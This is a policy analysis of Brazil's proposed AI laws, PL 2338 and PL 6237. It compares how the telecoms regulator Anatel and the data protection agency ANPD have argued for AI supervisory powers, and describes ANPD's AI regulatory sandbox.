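# Anatel, ANPD and the question of who supervises AI in Brazil

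## What the AI supervisor would do under the two bills

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The bill that has come closest to becoming one, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill), passed the Senate on 10 December 2024 and then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The law would need a federal body to write common rules, coordinate the existing regulators and supervise the uses of AI that none of them covers. Anatel and ANPD have both presented themselves as fit for this kind of work.

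The Agência Nacional de Telecomunicações (Anatel) is Brazil's telecoms regulator, set up under the General Telecommunications Law of 1997. It licenses operators, manages the radio spectrum and can fine companies that break its service rules. The Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) enforces the General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD) and has duties under a 2025 law on protecting children online. ANPD began as a National Authority and kept its initials when it became an agency.

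PL 2338 and a companion bill that the government submitted in December 2025, PL 6237/2025, both give the central role to ANPD. But each industry's existing regulator would hold much of the power over any particular AI system, and in telecoms that regulator is Anatel.

### PL 2338 in Congress

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original bill of 2023 left the executive to choose the supervisor. A temporary Senate committee rewrote the bill during 2024, and its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented drafts in June, July and November. After the draft of 28 November, he gave the committee a supplement, *Complementação de Voto*, with a new text of the bill. Article 4 of that text defines the "competent authority" generically, as a federal entity with technical and decision-making autonomy that coordinates a national system for AI regulation, the SIA. Article 45 names ANPD as that authority. None of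 the changes that Gomes lists after 28 November affects this choice.

The bill still had the same wording in 2025. The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma quotes it in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), an opinion on how the bill divides powers, commissioned by the data protection organisation Data Privacy Brasil. The opinion also cites an April 2024 proposal, from a group at the university Fundação Getulio Vargas, that already had ANPD as the system's central body. So the Senate did name ANPD, but it left the executive to decide which sector regulators would join the system.

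Late in 2024, Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus objected to the coordinating authority's power over activities that have no regulator of their own. They proposed deleting the two provisions that granted it, which they saw as an overlap and an undue concentration of power. Gomes kept the power and reworded one of the provisions, Article 47, to make clear that the authority acts only where no sector regulator exists. The text that Palma quotes includes Article 47 but no longer has the duplicate provision.

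The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Two dates in May 2026, the 19th and the 27th, passed without a vote. In June, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report. Motta also made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate. Such agreement would help because, if deputies amend a bill that began in the Senate, the amendments go back to the senators.

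Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July the vote had slipped until after the October elections. *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições* (Bitencourt, 2026) attributes the delay to politics, as Motta saw no use in hurrying while relations between the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, and President Lula were strained. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill appears to still be in the Chamber in early December 2026. That month the Chamber approved a separate technology bill on competition, which would stop large platforms from favouring their own products. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026)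 reports that the competition bill now goes to the Senate.

### From general rules to fines

The article numbers here follow the committee text of late 2024. The coordinating authority would start by writing rules that bind everyone. Article 46 gives it three subjects:

- the information that organisations must publish about their use of AI;
- the procedure for an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a study of a system's effects on fundamental rights and of ways to reduce the harm;
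- the procedure for reporting serious incidents.

A further clause lets the authority issue general rules on AI in the country, and that clause has no list of subjects.

Sector regulators write the specific rules for their own industries, within the general rules. They also largely decide which systems count as high-risk and so carry the heaviest duties. Article 14 lists twelve kinds of high-risk use, from medical diagnosis to border control. Each sector regulator turns these into precise lists for its own market, and the coordinating authority publishes the combined list. The sector regulator also receives the impact assessments and decides when a company may skip or simplify an obligation. Its decisions take precedence (*em caráter prevalente*, in Article 16) on technical and sector-specific questions.

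Article 4 rules out any hierarchy between the coordinating authority, ANPD, and the sector regulators, so ANPD could not give Anatel orders as its superior. It could sign agreements with Anatel on how to divide responsibilities, and it would chair a cooperation council. It could also comment on sector regulators' regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited trials of new products.

Article 47 would give ANPD much stronger powers. Where an economic activity has no regulator of its own, ANPD alone would make the rules, inspect and punish violations.

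Inspection mostly follows the same split. Sector regulators supervise their own industries and receive reports of serious incidents. But Article 49 also lets the coordinating authority audit high-risk systems or order an audit, with no exception for industries that have a regulator. Article 12 lets it change a system's risk classification, in collaboration with the sector regulators. These two powers would let ANPD act on AI systems in telecommunications, the industry Anatel regulates.

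The penalties in Article 50 start with a warning. Fines go up to R$50 million per infringement or, for a private company, up to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil. A regulator could also publicise the infringement, bar the company from sandboxes for up to five years, forbid it to process certain databases, or suspend the system, permanently if necessary. Sector regulators would impose penalties within their own fields. ANPD would set the penalty procedure and the method for calculating fines, and could take urgent measures before a case ends if it feared irreparable harm.

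### Why the government sent a second bill

PL 2338 has a legal weakness because a senator introduced it. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies, and the courts have applied this rule to laws that give such bodies new duties. Brazilian lawyers call a breach of the rule a defect of initiative (*vício de iniciativa*), and the president's signature does not cure it. The articles that appoint ANPD and assign powers are therefore open to challenge. If a court struck them down, companies would still have their duties, but it would be unclear who could enforce those duties.

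The government's own bill is dated 8 December 2025. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces its text and the memorandum that the ministers of management, social communication and justice sent to the president. The ministers cite no constitutional rule in the memorandum. They describe the progress of PL 2338 and then say it is necessary and timely for the executive to propose how it should organise itself for AI. The defect of initiative is still the best explanation for the bill, since much of it repeats powers that the Senate had already approved.

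The government would put a new council, the Conselho Brasileiro para Inteligência Artificial (CBIA), at the top of the SIA. Its members would be the head of ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries, which the bill does not name. The council would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which ANPD and the sector regulators would have to carry out. It would also set guidelines for coordinating the sector regulators' powers and could require a review of what counts as high-risk.

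ANPD would then have its own list of powers and the residual role, while the sector regulators would continue to supervise their own industries. One advisory committee would have members from civil society and business, and another would have scientists and experts. The first is abbreviated CRIA, the same acronym PL 2338 uses for the cooperation council that ANPD would chair.

PL 2338 places no political body above the coordinating authority within the SIA. The government's version would put the CBIA above it, and ANPD would have one seat there alongside as many as five ministers. That version would also move several powers from the coordinator to whichever body supervises the sector.

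| Power | PL 2338 (committee text) | PL 6237 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding general rules | Coordinating authority (ANPD) | ANPD, under the council's guidelines |
| Audits of high-risk systems | Coordinating authority | Sector regulator, or ANPD where there is none |
| Changing a system's risk classification | Coordinating authority, in collaboration with sector regulators | Sector regulator, or ANPD where there is none |
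| Anonymous complaints | Coordinating authority | Sector regulator, or ANPD where there is none |
| New kinds of high-risk use | The SIA, with sector regulators drawing up the lists | Sector regulator, or ANPD where there is none, by a procedure that ANPD standardises |

Under PL 6237, ANPD would have little direct contact with companies in industries that have their own regulator, apart from joint investigations and its existing work on personal data. Anatel's technical staff had asked for sector regulators to keep their powers, and later backed the bill.

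PL 6237 would create a supervisor with very little to enforce if it passed without PL 2338. It refers repeatedly to obligations "in this law", but nearly all the obligations on companies are in PL 2338, as are the fines and the initial list of high-risk uses.

### Where general rules end

Palma supports the basic design. She argues that a single "super agency" could not work because no one body could have the knowledge or the budget to regulate uses as different as monitoring dams and reading medical tests, and because industry might capture it. In her view, the coordinating authority should be a generalist that writes rules to give the system a minimum of uniformity and addresses specific questions only in exceptional cases.

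Her main objection is that PL 2338 does not define "general rules", which she argues leaves the power unlimited. ANPD could interpret the power so broadly that it regulated some subjects completely, including matters that belong to the sector regulators. She would restrict the power to cases that a statute specifies, the exercise of the rights in the bill, safeguards against systemic risk or emergencies, and the coordination of the SIA. Her changes would narrow ANPD's power, although one of Data Privacy Brasil's questions to her was how to reinforce ANPD's role as a coordinator.

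PL 6237 leaves this problem in place. It lets ANPD issue binding general rules on whatever the law's obligations require. It names three subjects close to those in PL 2338, but introduces them with "including", so the list does not limit ANPD's power. The bill also lacks the phrase that gives sector regulators precedence on technical matters. The new council's guidelines might restrain ANPD, but that limit would be political, and ministers could change it.

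The government's bill, PL 6237, handles a second problem better. PL 2338 often has ANPD act "in collaboration with" other members of the SIA, and Palma asks what happens if one of them disagrees. She interprets the phrase to mean that they may give an opinion beforehand and ANPD then decides alone, since a system that required every member's consent would be unworkable. PL 6237 makes nearly the same arrangement explicit. ANPD must consult the other members before it issues general rules, but their contributions do not bind it. It must publish its analysis of them together with a regulatory impact analysis.

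That may give Anatel little protection. Palma cites a survey that found federal agencies had issued 50.1% of their rules without an impact analysis.

ANPD and the sector regulators would hold some of the same powers. Under PL 2338, for example, each could write its own sandbox rules, and Palma expects companies to shop around for the most favourable. She proposes leaving most sandboxes to the sector regulators and having ANPD run those for high-risk or cross-sector systems, for fields without a regulator, and for its own learning.

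### A telecoms operator's customer-service system

If a mobile operator uses an AI system to run its customer service, the sector regulator is Anatel, provided that the executive lists Anatel as a member of the SIA, which it almost certainly would. Palma uses Anatel as her example of a regulator with full institutional capacity to regulate AI.

Customers have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, whatever the level of risk. ANPD would decide how the operator presents the information it publishes about its use of AI. Whether the system is high-risk depends on what it does. The Article 14 list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets, keeps or loses an essential service, but not answering questions about a phone bill. Anatel would have to say whether a phone contract is an essential service and whether the system really determines the outcome.

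If Anatel classified the system as high-risk, customers could demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and ask for a human to review it. ANPD would set the deadlines for the explanation. The operator would send its impact assessment and reports of serious incidents to Anatel, which would investigate and punish breaches. ANPD could still order its own audit under PL 2338, whereas Anatel would make that decision under PL 6237. Under either bill, a leak of customers' data would also involve ANPD under the LGPD, so one incident could lead to two proceedings.

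A rule such as "a customer must be able to reach a human within five minutes" is the hard case, because ANPD could call it a general rule about the right to human review and Anatel could call it a service standard for telecoms. Under Palma's four-part test, ANPD could require every high-risk system to offer a way to reach a human, since this concerns the exercise of a right. The five-minute limit looks more like a matter for Anatel. PL 2338 as it stands would let ANPD set both requirements.

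### A hiring tool

A retail chain buys software that filters job applications. The risk level is clear, because Article 14 of PL 2338 lists recruitment and the screening of candidates. It is less clear who would supervise the software, because retail has no regulator of its own. The Ministry of Labour enforces employment law across the whole economy, but the bill defines sector authorities as bodies that regulate specific sectors, and it gives the ministry a role only in drafting guidelines on work. ANPD, as residual regulator, would therefore supervise the tool unless the executive listed the ministry as a sector authority anyway.

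ANPD would then do all the work that ANPD and Anatel share in the telecoms case. It would write both the general and the specific rules, audit the tool, hear complaints from rejected applicants and impose the fines. Palma accepts the legal logic, since the bill aims to leave no activity unregulated, but doubts that one authority could do this work for every such activity in the country. She worries that these activities would be regulated only on paper, and suggests that the coordinating authority help to create sector regulators where none exist.

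It is harder to tell who regulates the same software if the buyer is the mobile operator. Article 47 gives ANPD residual power over economic activities that have no sector regulator, but telecoms has one. Article 48 gives Anatel power over AI only within its existing legal remit, and recruitment is hardly part of telecoms regulation. A literal reading of the two articles could leave the tool with no regulator except ANPD in its general role. Lawyers call this a negative conflict of powers, in which each body considers the other responsible.

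PL 6237 has the same gap, but it would require ANPD to publish a combined list of high-risk uses with the sector regulator for each. The entry for recruitment could settle whether the operator answers to Anatel or to ANPD.

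## Anatel's case and its later support for ANPD as coordinator

In 2023, Anatel's leaders argued in one Senate speech for a larger role for the agency in digital markets and warned in another against giving AI supervision to an inexperienced regulator. PL 2338 still left the executive to choose the AI supervisor at the time, but neither speech included a formal bid for the job. By January 2026, Anatel's own regulatory staff were backing ANPD as coordinator.

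### What Anatel's leaders told the Senate

Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, presented the agency's plan for 2023–2027 to the infrastructure committee on 22 August 2023. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *32ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura* (2023), he wanted to reposition an agency created to provide landlines and payphones, which almost nobody wanted any more. He proposed replacing the telecoms framework with one for the whole "digital ecosystem", covering both networks and internet services. Anatel had hired researchers at the University of Brasília to work on it.

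Much of Baigorri's argument was about competition. Pay-TV companies have to carry public channels and meet quotas for Brazilian content, while streaming services compete for the same customers without those duties. Anatel could repeal some of the old rules but could not impose any on the streaming services. Baigorri also wanted "an agency" with the power to punish apps that ignored Brazilian law. He mentioned AI in his presentation only as one of the subjects on which Anatel represents Brazil at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms body.

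Baigorri did not say which agency should punish the apps, but he almost certainly meant Anatel. People called Anatel when someone cloned their WhatsApp account or when Netflix raised its charges. During the previous elections, courts had sent it 22 orders to block sites and apps. Baigorri took this as recognition of Anatel's maturity. But he also said that no Brazilian body had the power to deal with such problems, and that people came to Anatel because they had nowhere else to go. The calls are good evidence of a gap in the law, but they do little to show that Anatel should fill it.

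Two months later, the Senate's temporary committee on AI held a hearing on how to organise regulation. Abraão Balbino, Anatel's executive superintendent, attended on Baigorri's behalf, and ANPD director Miriam Wimmer represented her agency's president, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 9ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023).

Balbino wanted the law to set principles and transparency rules, with few detailed prohibitions. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he argued that bodies with the necessary powers already existed. He said nobody could create a regulator able to inspect and monitor AI in a year, because a regulatory culture grows out of practices that people try, find useful and keep. Anatel, he said, had spent 25 years developing such a culture. He added that a body can take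 five or ten years after Congress picks it to become capable of applying the rules.

He also compared AI with medicines. Health regulators know which drugs need a prescription because they have studied the risks for decades. Some AI systems would probably need approval or certification too, but nobody yet knew which ones. Senators were already discussing who would certify them, but he thought it was too early to favour "bodies A or B".

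The advice's test of age and experience favoured Anatel over ANPD, which was then not quite three years old. Taken literally, though, the advice would have stopped Congress from naming any agency, including Anatel. Another witness, Hélio Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce, said, without naming them, that some Brazilian authorities were already claiming powers over AI.

The two Anatel speeches are also hard to reconcile. Baigorri had complained that no public body had power over apps, while Balbino said that existing bodies were already equipped to handle the risks of AI. They had different problems in mind, since Balbino was responding to fears about deepfakes in the next elections, but those problems overlap when a deepfake spreads through a messaging app.

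### Wimmer's testimony for ANPD

Wimmer spoke before Balbino but had already answered most of his case. She thought it was a mistake to choose between centralised and decentralised regulation. Under the LGPD, the data protection law, sector regulators keep their powers while ANPD has the final say within the administration on how to interpret it. She proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with a central authority, a permanent forum of regulators and an advisory council for society.

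Unlike Balbino, who had cited long experience in one industry, Wimmer cited ANPD's short record across nearly all of them. The LGPD applies to almost every business and public body, so ANPD already dealt with Anatel, the Central Bank, the securities regulator and the authorities for health and education. She also pointed to duties and rights common to the LGPD and PL 2338, including impact assessments, incident reports and the review of automated decisions. She acknowledged that the overlap is incomplete, since an AI system can cause a serious incident without involving anyone's personal data.

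Wimmer partly conceded the point about capacity. She said ANPD saw itself as able to take the cross-sector view, but any new powers would depend on strengthening it and giving it the independence and autonomy that the regulatory agencies and the competition authority, Cade, already had. Balbino had listed similar requirements for a regulator but stressed how long such weaknesses take to fix, while Wimmer treated ANPD's weakness as something Congress could fix.

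Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of the Brazilian Mint, argued that neither agency should be the coordinator. He wanted each sector's regulator to write the detailed rules, because self-driving cars, medical devices and credit scores carry such different risks. He thought elected government, not technical staff, should handle coordination. The ministerial council in PL 6237 partly matches his proposal.

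### How far Anatel's strengths extend beyond telecoms

Anatel is a mature regulator, and some of its experience would carry over to AI. It has already learned to run public consultations, defend its decisions in court and keep its distance from large companies. But the same argument applies equally to other established regulators, and Balbino himself mentioned that the Central Bank is much older than Anatel. This experience is a good reason to let existing regulators supervise AI in their own industries, as both bills do, but it does little to justify putting one of them in charge of coordinating the others.

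Baigorri said Anatel had about 1,400 civil servants, half of them in Brasília and half spread across the country, with an office in every state capital. That network suits inspecting antennas, radio signals and uncertified equipment. It would be less useful for auditing software, where a regulator mainly needs people who can examine data, tests and documentation. The staff also have plenty of work already, with 336 million telecoms contracts in Brazil by Baigorri's count.

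Anatel's discretionary budget, the part left after salaries and other compulsory spending, is much smaller than its income. In slides for the Chamber of Deputies, Anatel (2025) put this budget at R$213.0 million for 2024, or 6.3% of the R$3.37 billion it collected that year. The budget was R$199.3 million in 2020, so it grew by about 7% in four years, well below inflation. A new AI department would compete for money from this budget.

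ANPD is a much smaller body, and it was still building its capacity three years after the hearing. The telecoms news site TeleSíntese reported that the measure turning ANPD into a regulatory agency, as approved by a joint committee of Congress, created new posts without increasing spending. In slides from December 2025, ANPD still listed AI among the subjects carried over from its 2023–2024 regulatory agenda. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, describes an AI centre that ANPD was setting up in September 2026 to train specialists and obtain infrastructure. Balbino's warning about time has proved fairly accurate. But Anatel would also have had to build most of this expertise, because few of its staff have probably had reason to study hiring software or medical diagnosis.

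Anatel's enforcement experience is harder to transfer to AI. In the 5G auction, it sold spectrum worth about R$44 billion for R$4 billion in cash and R$40 billion in obligations to extend coverage. Operators had to back those obligations with financial guarantees. If an operator misses the schedule, Anatel can fine it and then cash in the guarantee. This is strong leverage, but it comes from owning something the operator needs. A hospital or retailer that uses AI does not depend on Anatel for a spectrum licence, so Anatel would have to rely on the fines and suspensions in the AI law, which ANPD would also have.

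The senators at Baigorri's hearing did not regard Anatel as a model enforcer either. Jayme Campos of Mato Grosso said that it often left much to be desired, and described a community of some 14,000 people with no mobile signal. Baigorri replied that about 8,500 districts still lacked coverage. Operators were contracted to reach 7,300 of them by 2028. He also said that complaints to Anatel had fallen from 0.62 to 0.46 per thousand customers. The record is respectable, but failures in telecoms service are much easier to see than bias in an algorithm.

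Anatel's most distinctive asset is its knowledge of networks. Balbino told senators that 6G, which he expected in ten to twelve years, would be one large AI application by design. Operators already use AI to predict faults, plan new capacity and reduce energy use. Much of this involves operational data about equipment, so ANPD's experience with personal data would help little. If ANPD, as coordinator, tried to regulate these systems in detail, it would probably do so badly, but Anatel can supervise them without being the coordinator.

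The best evidence that Anatel knows about AI outside telecoms is its international work. Balbino had chaired the committee that produced a UN resolution on AI, and Anatel was finalising an agreement with Unesco to study how Brazil applies Unesco's ethical recommendation on AI. Such work gives officials a wide view of AI, but it does not involve investigating companies or deciding whether a system is too dangerous to use, and the coordinator would need to do both.

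### Anatel's existing work on AI

Anatel has already acted on AI in the telecoms industry without waiting for Congress. Article 40 of its Resolution 777/2025, on telecoms services, contains eight principles for AI. The agency has also opened an inquiry into the chatbot of Vivo, one of the country's three big mobile operators. Both measures concern companies that Anatel already regulates, and neither requires it to become the national AI supervisor. If an AI law passes, the agency will have to fit its principles within ANPD's general rules.

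In 2025 Anatel was also consulting the public on AI. IAB's *Indicação 82/2025* (2025) describes the aim as setting principles for responsible use, both by telecoms companies and in Anatel's own inspections. The AI policy that Anatel adopted in June 2026 covers only the agency's own use of AI and adds no duties for telecoms operators or companies in other industries.

More rules for the sector may follow. Bucco (2026), in *Agenda 2027-2028 da Anatel tem IA, cibersegurança e revisão do STFC*, reports that AI is among the 32 items in Anatel's draft regulatory agenda for 2027-2028, which was due to go to public consultation. Other items include cybersecurity, spectrum and the sharing of utility poles. In early 2026, Anatel was also preparing technical requirements for data centres that connect to telecoms networks and its first regulatory sandbox. The sandbox would give the agency practice for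 the AI sandboxes in PL 2338, though it is not specifically for AI.

### Report 183/2025

Anatel's place in the debate changed while the Senate was rewriting PL 2338. In April 2024 the rapporteur proposed that sector bodies such as Anatel and the Central Bank work under a coordinating authority, which the executive would choose. ANPD (2024) cited this proposal in its comments on the bill and called itself the most suitable body to lead.

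Anatel still regarded AI as a field for growth. In slides for a hackathon at the technical college CEFET-MG, Anatel (2025) listed AI under the heading of expanding its work in the digital environment, with "ANPD" in brackets beside it. The entry for digital platforms had "ANPD e Cade" in brackets. Anatel did not explain the brackets in the slides, and they could mean either that it would share the work or that another body would lead it. But the slides suggest that, before the government's bill of December 2025, Anatel was already taking the other two authorities into account in planning its digital expansion.

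Anatel stated its position most clearly in Report 183/2025, which it published in early January 2026 and which the law firm Lefosse (2026) summarises in a telecoms bulletin. In the report, Anatel's Superintendence of Planning and Regulation, the department that prepares its rules, supports the approval of PL 6237. The superintendence considers a national system with many regulators essential because AI needs coherent rules across the industries that use it. It accepts ANPD as the overall coordinator but wants the bill to preserve and strengthen sector agencies' powers in their own fields.

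The superintendence now favoured ANPD as coordinator, a clear change from 2023, when Balbino had thought it too early to favour any body. The position on sector regulators' powers changed much less. Balbino had warned against a law that ignored each sector's regulatory culture, and the report contains a similar demand, made as a comment on a specific bill.

Anatel also gives up very little by supporting ANPD, because PL 6237 moves several of the coordinator's powers to sector regulators. When Anatel asks to "preserve" sector powers, it is mostly asking to keep what the government has offered. Its request to "strengthen" them goes further. The obvious additions would be the precedence on technical questions that PL 2338 offers and a binding say in ANPD's general rules. Either would make ANPD a weaker coordinator than the government intends.

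The report should not be treated as a decision by Anatel as a whole, because the board of directors, the Conselho Diretor, makes the agency's final decisions. Lefosse's bulletin attributes the report to the superintendence and mentions no board vote on PL 6237. Approval elsewhere in the agency is not final. For example, according to the same bulletin, Anatel's lawyers had approved a draft plan for a mediation centre, but it still needed a board decision before it could go to public consultation. The board could take a different view of the AI bill, although there is no sign that it has.

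### The platform competition bill

Congress has also considered a bill on competition between online platforms, PL 2768/2022 by Deputy João Maia, which would have made Anatel the supervisor of digital platforms. This role was close to the wider mandate that Baigorri described to senators in 2023, and it would have given the agency authority over companies without a telecoms licence.

TeleSíntese's *Cade substitui Anatel em proposta de regulação da concorrência entre plataformas digitais* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chamber's economic development committee approved a new text by Deputy Any Ortiz, which gives that role to Cade instead of Anatel. Under this version, a rival platform or a business that sells through a platform could file a complaint. If Cade's investigators found signs of anticompetitive conduct, they could open a case, hear the platform's defence and possibly negotiate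 a settlement.

The committee changed the type of oversight as well as the supervisor. It replaced general supervision of platforms with the investigation of particular cases, which is what a competition authority normally does, so its choice does not necessarily reflect a low opinion of Anatel. An AI coordinator would have to write rules and monitor systems continuously, and an agency like Anatel is a more natural candidate for that work than it was under Ortiz's text.

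Even so, in both cases lawmakers preferred a body that already deals with a type of harm throughout the economy, Cade for unfair competition and ANPD for the misuse of personal data, over Anatel, with its knowledge of networks. Anatel's expertise is most useful for problems in telecoms itself, and lawmakers have been reluctant to treat the rest of the digital economy as an extension of that industry.

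## ANPD's case: studies, sandbox and legal status

ANPD first argued for a role in AI supervision in July 2023, two months after PL 2338 reached the Senate. It has since added technical studies, a regulatory sandbox and a stronger legal status to its case, but it still mainly argues that it already does part of an AI supervisor's work under the LGPD, because AI systems often use personal data.

### The overlap with the LGPD

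The argument comes from *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023), which ANPD published as its official position. The paper compares the original bill with the LGPD and finds overlap in people's rights, the systems that count as high-risk and the duties of companies.

The closest match is Article 20 of the LGPD. It lets people ask for a review of a decision that affects their interests if a company made it solely by automated processing of their personal data. The company must explain its criteria, and ANPD can audit the system for discrimination. PL 2338 contained a similar right, but only for decisions with "relevant legal effects" or a significant impact on the person. A customer whom a shop's software had classed as a low spender might therefore qualify for a review under the LGPD but not under PL 2338. Machado and colleagues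 expected legal uncertainty because the bill did not mention Article 20.

The LGPD and the bill also overlap on impact assessments. The LGPD already provides for a report on data processing that could endanger people's rights, and a facial recognition system would need both that report and the bill's algorithmic impact assessment. Many high-risk systems also learn from large collections of personal data. One example in the analysis is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018 because it favoured men for technical jobs.

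Machado and colleagues go too far in arguing that finding discriminatory effects necessarily involves assessing the use of sensitive personal data, which is ANPD's responsibility. The bill also covers discrimination by age and social class, and the LGPD does not classify either as sensitive data.

They conclude that choosing a new regulator or another existing one would fragment the rules. Two authorities could regulate the same right to an explanation, or both punish a company for the same conduct. They also cite a joint opinion in which the European Union's two data protection bodies recommended that data protection authorities supervise AI. This is weak support because those bodies had much the same interest in that outcome as ANPD.

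The overlap supports involving ANPD more than it supports putting it in charge. Naming ANPD as coordinator would not end the duplication, because a mobile operator could still face separate proceedings from Anatel and ANPD. It would help most in industries without their own regulator, where ANPD would apply both laws itself.

As Wimmer acknowledged to senators, the argument is weakest for harms that involve no personal data. Machado and colleagues compare the bill's duty to report serious incidents with the LGPD's duty to report data breaches. But the incidents the bill covers include danger to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment. Experience with leaked customer records is of little use when software that controls a water network fails. A sector regulator could often investigate, but where none existed, ANPD would have to.

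ANPD does not need a new law to act where personal data are involved. In a reply to the news outlet Aos Fatos, ANPD (2023) said that ChatGPT's use of personal data already fell within its powers, and that it could consider users' complaints and check whether the processing was lawful.

### What ANPD asked the Senate for

ANPD developed the proposal in Technical Note 16/2023, dated 17 October 2023. According to the summary in *ANPD's Compiled Technical Notes In 2023* (Allevato, 2024), ANPD would be the central authority, working with sector regulators and an advisory council. The executive would make policy for developing AI. The government's later bill instead places a ministerial council above ANPD.

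ANPD then proposed detailed amendments in May 2024. Its *PL 2338* (2024) supported a "hybrid" system in which sector regulators would keep a role, but asked for much more power than a coordinator needs. The Senate committee's text of late 2024 gave ANPD only part of what it had asked for.

| Subject | ANPD's request, May 2024 | Committee text, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties under the AI law | ANPD alone | Sector regulators in their own fields, ANPD elsewhere |
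| Overlapping powers over AI | ANPD's powers prevail | Sector regulators take precedence on technical and sector-specific questions |
| High-risk uses | Criteria in the law, with any lists left to regulation | Twelve uses in the law, which sector regulators make more precise |
| Subjects of general rules | An open list | Three named subjects, plus a general power |

ANPD justified its requests by the need for consistency. It wanted the final say within the administration on what the law means, so that a citizen's rights would not change completely from one industry to another. Consistency is a good reason for common rules on explanations and human review, but it is less convincing for penalties, because a regulator that understands the technical failure is often better able to judge how serious it was.

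The draft also gave the coordinator "full" powers where no sector regulator existed. ANPD wanted to delete that clause because it implied that the coordinator had only partial powers elsewhere. Under its amendment, ANPD could have made rules for regulated industries too, after consulting their regulators. The Senate kept the clause.

### Technical studies and the 2024 call for contributions

ANPD publishes a series of studies on new technologies, the *Radar Tecnológico*. The third volume examines advances in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and the risks it poses to privacy under the LGPD. ANPD (2026) released an English translation in July 2026. A later volume covers deepfakes, and Lobato reports that others will cover data scraping and ransomware. ANPD has also commissioned five studies through the UN Development Programme, on subjects including AI agents and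 delivery workers' data, to inform its debates on new rules in 2027.

On 6 November 2024, ANPD opened a public call for contributions on how the LGPD applies to AI. It asked 15 questions and extended the deadline to 24 January 2025. ANPD (2025) counted 124 participants. Half were individuals, a quarter were companies, 22% were civil society organisations and 3% were public institutions.

Participants disagreed most clearly about the LGPD's principle of necessity, which limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for its purpose. Some argued that large-scale AI training was incompatible with the principle. Others replied that the principle allows large volumes of data if the purpose is legitimate and the company has suitable safeguards.

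Two other objections are relevant to ANPD's claim to lead. Some participants said that the LGPD should apply only when a system processes personal data, which some models do not. Some also thought it impractical to fit training that needs large amounts of data into the current LGPD. If the second objection is right, the LGPD is an awkward starting point for supervising even some AI systems that use personal data.

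The call has led to one proposed item for ANPD's 2027–2028 regulatory agenda, guidelines on the right to a review under Article 20. This is slow progress, since Article 20 was central to ANPD's case in 2023 and the agency was still at the planning stage three years later. ANPD (2026) reported in a planning note that it had finished one of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 agenda, was working on 17 and had not started the last.

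### Three companies in a sandbox

The sandbox is ANPD's best chance to show that it can examine AI systems as well as write about them. The agency began planning it in 2023. *Voto nº 27/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD* (Leitão, 2023) records one director's vote on sending the proposal to public consultation. In the consultation document, ANPD said it wanted evidence for possible regulation, more transparent algorithms and responsible innovation.

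ANPD issued Public Call 2/2025 for its sandbox on 27 June 2025 and published the results on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The sandbox had three places. The software industry association ABES said ANPD would provide no money or technical resources and the sandbox would run until December 2026. The selection criteria included the use of personal data and having a project already in development.

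Six companies passed the assessment. ANPD ranked Metatext first, Synapse AI second and IA Greenworld third, with Prevvine a tenth of a point behind. By the time testing began, Prevvine had taken IA Greenworld's place. The three participants work on very different problems:

- Metatext makes Guardion.AI, a security platform for generative AI and autonomous agents, and receives data from financial institutions.
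- Synapse AI is developing Trajetto, which manages the flow of people in rail transport using real-time data.
- Prevvine makes STAIDOC, a medical system built on language models adapted to Brazil.

ANPD planned six test cycles. In a full cycle, the companies complete technical forms about their systems. The technical team then runs tests, and each company receives an individual opinion to guide its next cycle.

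The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and covered only preparation. The law firm TozziniFreire dates the resulting monitoring report to 2 July. ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* contains no test results and no final conclusions on whether the products comply with the law.

The University of São Paulo does much of the technical work. Its centre for AI and machine learning drafted the forms, which ANPD approved. For Synapse, the centre set aside a computer and arranged a secure connection. For Prevvine, researchers connected the medical system to HarpIA, a university platform that stores prompts, answers and human assessments so that others can check them. Connecting the system to HarpIA took three rounds of adjustments.

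The plan for Prevvine was to have five health professionals from different parts of Brazil write 30 prompts each. Such a test should reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If the system made a dangerous error in 1% of its answers, there would be about a 22% chance that none of the 150 answers contained one.

Metatext had more difficulty. ANPD and the company narrowed its tests to the tool's transparency and the anonymisation of bank customers' data. At the end of the first cycle, the university team had not yet settled on a method, and the companies were sending documents to the centre coordinator's mailbox instead of the shared platform they were supposed to use. These problems are ordinary for a pilot, but they suggest that even three systems require a lot of work.

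According to Lobato, the sandbox was in its final testing phase by September 2026, and ANPD expected to publish complete results by the end of October. Good results would show that ANPD and its partners can gain access to code, design useful tests and turn technical findings into legal questions. They could also help ANPD decide what evidence to demand from other companies about automated decisions.

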